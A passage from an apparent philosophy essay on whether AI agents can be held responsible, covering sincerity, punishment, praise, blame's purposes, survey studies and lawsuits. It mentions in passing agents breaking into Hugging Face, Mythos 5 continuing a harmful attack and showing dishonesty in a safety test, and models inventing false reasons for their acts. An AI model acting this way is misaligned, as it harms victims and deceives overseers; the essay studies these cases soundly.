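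For Kropf, a good answer must be sincere and appeal to moral standards that other people could accept. A robot that says "I'm sorry, Tom" has given an answer, though it feels no remorse. The robot might be sincere in a minimal sense if its words reliably reflected the processes that guided it. Kropf thinks current robots cannot be sincere in a fuller sense, which requires reflecting on their reasons and standing by them.

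Language models may lack even minimal sincerity. In Lindsey's experiments, models that accepted a planted word as their own also invented a reason for choosing it. We would therefore need to check that an agent's explanation matches what caused the act. If the agent told Adeyemi that it had mistaken her file for a duplicate, testers could restore the file, label it as the only copy and see whether the agent left it alone.

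The agent should also be able to argue about its reason. If Adeyemi pointed out that the two files had different dates of birth, the agent should recognize the problem with its explanation and start checking dates of birth. It should also be able to reject a bad objection, because an agent that agreed with every complaint would be no better at this kind of conversation than one that agreed with none.

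An apology requires more than an explanation, because the person apologising accepts that she did something wrong and promises to make amends and do better. The agent could restore Adeyemi's file and work more carefully for the rest of the session, but if its weights stayed fixed and nobody kept its record, it would have no way to keep its promise the next day. A new instance that read about the deletion and apologised would be like a spokesman who apologises for something his company did before he joined. Such an apology can still be worth having, because the company can pay compensation and change its rules, and nobody expects a company to feel remorse. A friend's apology is worth much less without remorse. A machine without feelings might therefore be able to apologise as a company does, if it or its owner could keep the promise, but not as a friend does.

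### Whether anyone could punish a machine

Accountability also covers resentment and sanctions. Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper on autonomous weapons gives a well-known reason to think that machines cannot be accountable:

1. We can hold an agent responsible for a wrong only if we could punish it.
2. We cannot punish something that cannot suffer.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot suffer.
4. So we cannot hold an autonomous weapon responsible for a wrong.

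One objection to the second premise is that courts fine companies, which have no feelings of their own. A fine hinders what the company is trying to do. Sparrow could reply that fines work only because they hurt shareholders and managers. A machine with its own goals and no human members would be a better test. If a court banned Tesber, the ruthless taxi, from the roads for a month, that would frustrate its desire for profit, assuming it has one. Altehenger and Menges count frustrating a desire as a way of harming someone, though they doubt that blame alone would frustrate anything a machine wanted. It is unclear whether the ban would punish Tesber or only inconvenience its owner.

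The first premise is easier to reject. Suppose a murderer has a condition that prevents him from suffering, so that he is as content in prison as he was at home. He would still be guilty. Similarly, a machine might deserve blame even if its inability to suffer prevented us from punishing it.

John Danaher argued in 2016 that robots will create a retribution gap. When something terrible happens, people often want to punish whoever is to blame. If a robot caused the harm, it would not be a suitable target, and its makers might not have done anything bad enough to deserve punishment. Danaher worried that people would then look for scapegoats.

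How bad this gap would be depends on whether retribution is worth having. Altehenger and Menges reject the idea that it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer. If they are right, the gap leaves people with a wish for retribution that nobody can properly satisfy, but it is not an injustice. The family of someone killed by a robot could still get an explanation, compensation and a safer design. But if wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and a robot can do wrong but cannot suffer, the gap would be an injustice.

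Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, considers an artificial agent that responds to moral reasons but has no conscious experiences. A hospital has no reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors for a decision that involves moral judgement, but Semler thinks it should not be as indifferent between a human doctor and this agent. People can wrong the doctor but not the agent, and the doctor feels emotions, while the agent has at most states that work like them. Semler thinks these differences matter in relationships and for some forms of responsibility, even if humans don't make better moral decisions.

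Whether an agent can feel guilt could matter for whether blaming it is fitting. Suppose a woman dies because her doctor ignored a warning. Her family may want the doctor to feel guilty about what he did. An artificial agent that ignored the same warning could admit its mistake and correct it, but could not feel guilty. If resentment is essentially a demand for guilt, the family would be demanding something the agent could not give. But the agent might be able to meet the demand if resentment only asks that the wrongdoer acknowledge the wrong and change.

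The difference in moral status affects what people owe those they blame. If the family falsely accused the doctor, they would wrong him and owe him an apology, but they could not wrong an agent of the kind Semler describes. If a machine could suffer, it could be wronged, Sparrow's objection would no longer apply to it, and punishing it without good grounds would be cruel.

### Moral praise and credit for an achievement

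People praise each other for good will and for skill, and an act can show one without the other. A burglar who opens a difficult safe may deserve credit for his skill but no moral praise. A woman who gives a stranger her umbrella deserves moral praise, although anyone could have done it.

Tigard quotes Gwen Bradford's definition of an achievement as "a difficult process which culminates competently in a product". Danaher interprets "product" broadly enough to include outcomes such as finishing a marathon. Suppose an agent searches through thousands of chemical compounds and finds a treatment for a rare disease. If it used what it learned from each failure to choose the next compound, the discovery was not a fluke, and the agent seems to have made it competently. The search was difficult if that means few could do it. But if difficulty requires the kind of effort that tires people or tempts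 them to give up, it is unclear whether the agent made any. The researchers who chose the disease and built the agent would also deserve some of the credit.

Whether an agent deserves moral praise depends on why it acted. If an agent that found a treatment would have searched just as diligently for a poison, its success showed no concern for patients, and any moral praise belongs to the people who set the task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed considerable skill, but that is no reason to praise them morally. The agent that judged the attack malicious and stayed out is a better candidate, provided it stayed out because of that judgement.

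Gratitude is more personal than blame or praise because it responds to someone's good will towards oneself. A patient may be glad that a robot found her medicine, just as she may be glad of fine weather, but gratitude to the robot would be fitting only if it cared whether she got better. Saying "thank you" to it out of politeness is harmless and may help keep up a good habit.

### What blaming a machine could achieve

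If people can never wrong a machine, unfair blame matters less, and usefulness might be reason enough to blame it. Altehenger and Menges argue along these lines that we have a reason to blame AI systems if doing so still serves enough of the purposes that make blame valuable, although other reasons may outweigh this one. They have in mind systems with states that work like beliefs and desires. The table lists five of these purposes, with examples based on theirs.

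| Purpose | Example | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Changing behaviour | A car learns from complaints to slow down near pedestrians | A way to recognise blame and learn from it, or an engineer who acts on it |
| Moral conversation | People discuss whether a car should put speed before safety | Nothing, if people talk to each other |
| Protest | Pedestrians declare that the car's priorities are unacceptable | No ability to understand or respond |
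| Signalling | A diner objects when a robot waiter serves white customers first, which shows the other customers that she supports them | No ability to understand or respond |
| Managing relationships | A household stops relying on a system that neglects the staff rota | Priorities that can meet or disappoint people's expectations |

Altehenger and Menges are optimistic about the first purpose. They write that a machine that had learned from blame would not have weakness of will, and that good programming could prevent it from blaming others in return. In the replays of the Mythos 5 attack, the model continued even though it could say that this would harm a real person, which suggests that learning is less reliable than they expect.

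The other purposes of blame depend less on the machine. Altehenger and Menges point out that people condemn slaveholders and Nazis who died long ago. Doing so helps the living recognise and avoid similar wrongs, so blame can be worthwhile even when its target cannot hear it. But these people were responsible for what they did, so the example does not show that it can be worthwhile to blame something that was never responsible.

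If protest required nothing of its target, we could also protest against a landslide. Altehenger and Menges could reply that the car, unlike the landslide, has priorities that people can object to. This is a good reply, but it makes the value of protest depend partly on whether the protest fits the car. A pedestrian could also object to the car's priorities by complaining to its manufacturer, so we need a reason to blame the car as well. In their best example, the robot waiter ignores a black customer, and someone must respond immediately while the people at fault are elsewhere. An objection on the spot can support the customer in a way that a letter to the manufacturer cannot.

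Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, go further and propose that philosophers stop asking whether machines meet the conditions for moral agency. In their view, participants in that debate often talk past each other because they use different concepts of moral agency, and their conclusions don't establish how people should treat a machine. Behdadi and Munthe would instead ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency. The answer might change as a machine developed, much as adults hold a child more responsible as the child grows.

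This approach faces what Behdadi and Munthe call a demarcation problem. It may be hard to find a rule that excludes every machine without also excluding some humans who should be included. For instance, a rule that participants must be able to explain their reasons in words would exclude some people with aphasia but include many chatbots.

Behdadi and Munthe's proposal suits decisions that cannot wait, such as whether a hospital should let an AI system allocate beds. It is less successful as a way to avoid the older question of whether machines have what moral responsibility requires. They themselves ask whether a practice based on social value would also have us hold infants responsible. The obvious objection is that infants do not deserve to be held responsible, but to explain why, we have to say what they lack, and then we need to know whether machines lack it too.

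### Whether blaming machines protects their makers

Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that treating AI as a moral agent makes us forget that it is a tool built by people with their own, often corporate, interests. The more people humanise these systems, the more easily their creators can avoid responsibility. A bank that rejects a loan can say that "the algorithm decided", even though people chose the algorithm and what it should look for.

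Altehenger and Menges agree that there is a real danger of protecting the human culprit by blaming a machine. But they reply that their argument gives only one reason to blame a machine, and that this danger may be a stronger reason not to. They add that there may sometimes be no human culprit to protect.

*Find the Gap* recommends directing our responsibility practices at the people who design and use these systems, because they can appreciate moral considerations in a way machines cannot. It puts more emphasis on getting those people to act more responsibly in future than on assigning blame for the past. It quotes Tigard's observation that when we hold others to account, "we want to see that the future is better than the past". Fining a company that tested its product badly may achieve that, but scolding the product probably won't unless somebody uses the scolding to improve it.

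In principle, blaming a machine does not have to reduce anyone else's blame. Wasserziehr's warning is about what people will do in practice, and experiments can test that.

### How people assign blame

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 513 participants in the United States each read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew or did not know about the pollution. The story ended either with many people falling ill in a dry season or with heavy rain diluting the fertiliser so that nobody was harmed. Participants rated Jarvis's blame on a scale from 1 to 7.

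What Jarvis knew affected participants' ratings much more than what type of agent Jarvis was. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain, was 0.219 for knowledge and 0.038 for the type of agent. For ratings of how wrong the act was, it was 0.189 and 0.001. Participants also seemed to mean it literally when they said that the robot knew. When they could choose the more cautious statement that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, they did not prefer it for the robot any more than for the human.

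In one surprising exception, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company when people fell ill. If the robot knew about the pollution, they also blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people look for a human who is really responsible after serious harm, but have less need to when nobody is hurt. They also warn that if machines learn from blame, people who blame a robot less when it does more harm could train it to prefer the riskier course.

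Participants read that the robot could make decisions and, in half the versions of the story, that it knew about the pollution. The experiment therefore shows how people judge a robot if they accept those facts, but not whether they think any real robot knows things. Stuart and Kneer also accept that people's willingness to blame robots does not prove that robots are blameworthy.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, based their cases on real defendants in Florida. In one study, 200 participants assessed AI programs and humans that advised judges on bail. In another, 194 participants assessed AI programs and human judges that decided bail themselves. Each participant saw eight cases and rated statements about responsibility from −3 to 3.

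Participants blamed the AI programs and the humans to a similar degree, but blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all the kinds of responsibility studied. Answerability received the highest. Participants thought that both AI programs and humans should justify what they did, with no significant difference between the two when they made the decisions themselves. Human decision-makers received 0.461 points more praise than AI decision-makers, but there was no such difference between advisers. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may find it inappropriate to praise an AI program as they would a person.

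A more recent study, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), examined how people divide blame among several parties by adding a developer to stories about a human user and an AI system. Ratings of the user fell, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants held the developer causally responsible even when they thought the AI had played a leading part, which is mildly reassuring about Wasserziehr's worry. They judged a developer who skipped safety evaluations much like one who ignored the results for profit. The drop in the user's ratings suggests a different risk, that users might escape some criticism when there is a developer to blame.

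*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an earlier study that used stories based on well-known AI failures. When a story included a moral violation, participants judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but they judged the conduct of the organisation, programmers and users behind it no more wrong. In another study, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, and expected developers to pay more.

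*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some to an AI system and when they cannot. An AI system has no money to pay damages, so if jurors gave it 40% of the fault and the court could not collect that share from anyone else, the victim would lose 40% of the compensation. But if jurors cannot assign any fault to the AI, they may put too much on the nearest human operator, whom Madeleine Elish compared to the crumple zone of a car.

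### Whom institutions hold responsible

In October 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5's conduct in the UK AI Security Institute's test as "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgement would be fitting if the model were responsible in the attributability sense. The phrase could also be just a convenient name for a pattern of behaviour that engineers want to remove. Anthropic could look for the causes and train later models differently without deciding between these readings. That response is close to what Strawson called the objective attitude.

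The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California did not sue the agents, which had no money and had mostly stopped running months earlier. The state's claim is about what OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented, so a court could rule on it without deciding whether the agents had intentions or deserved blame.
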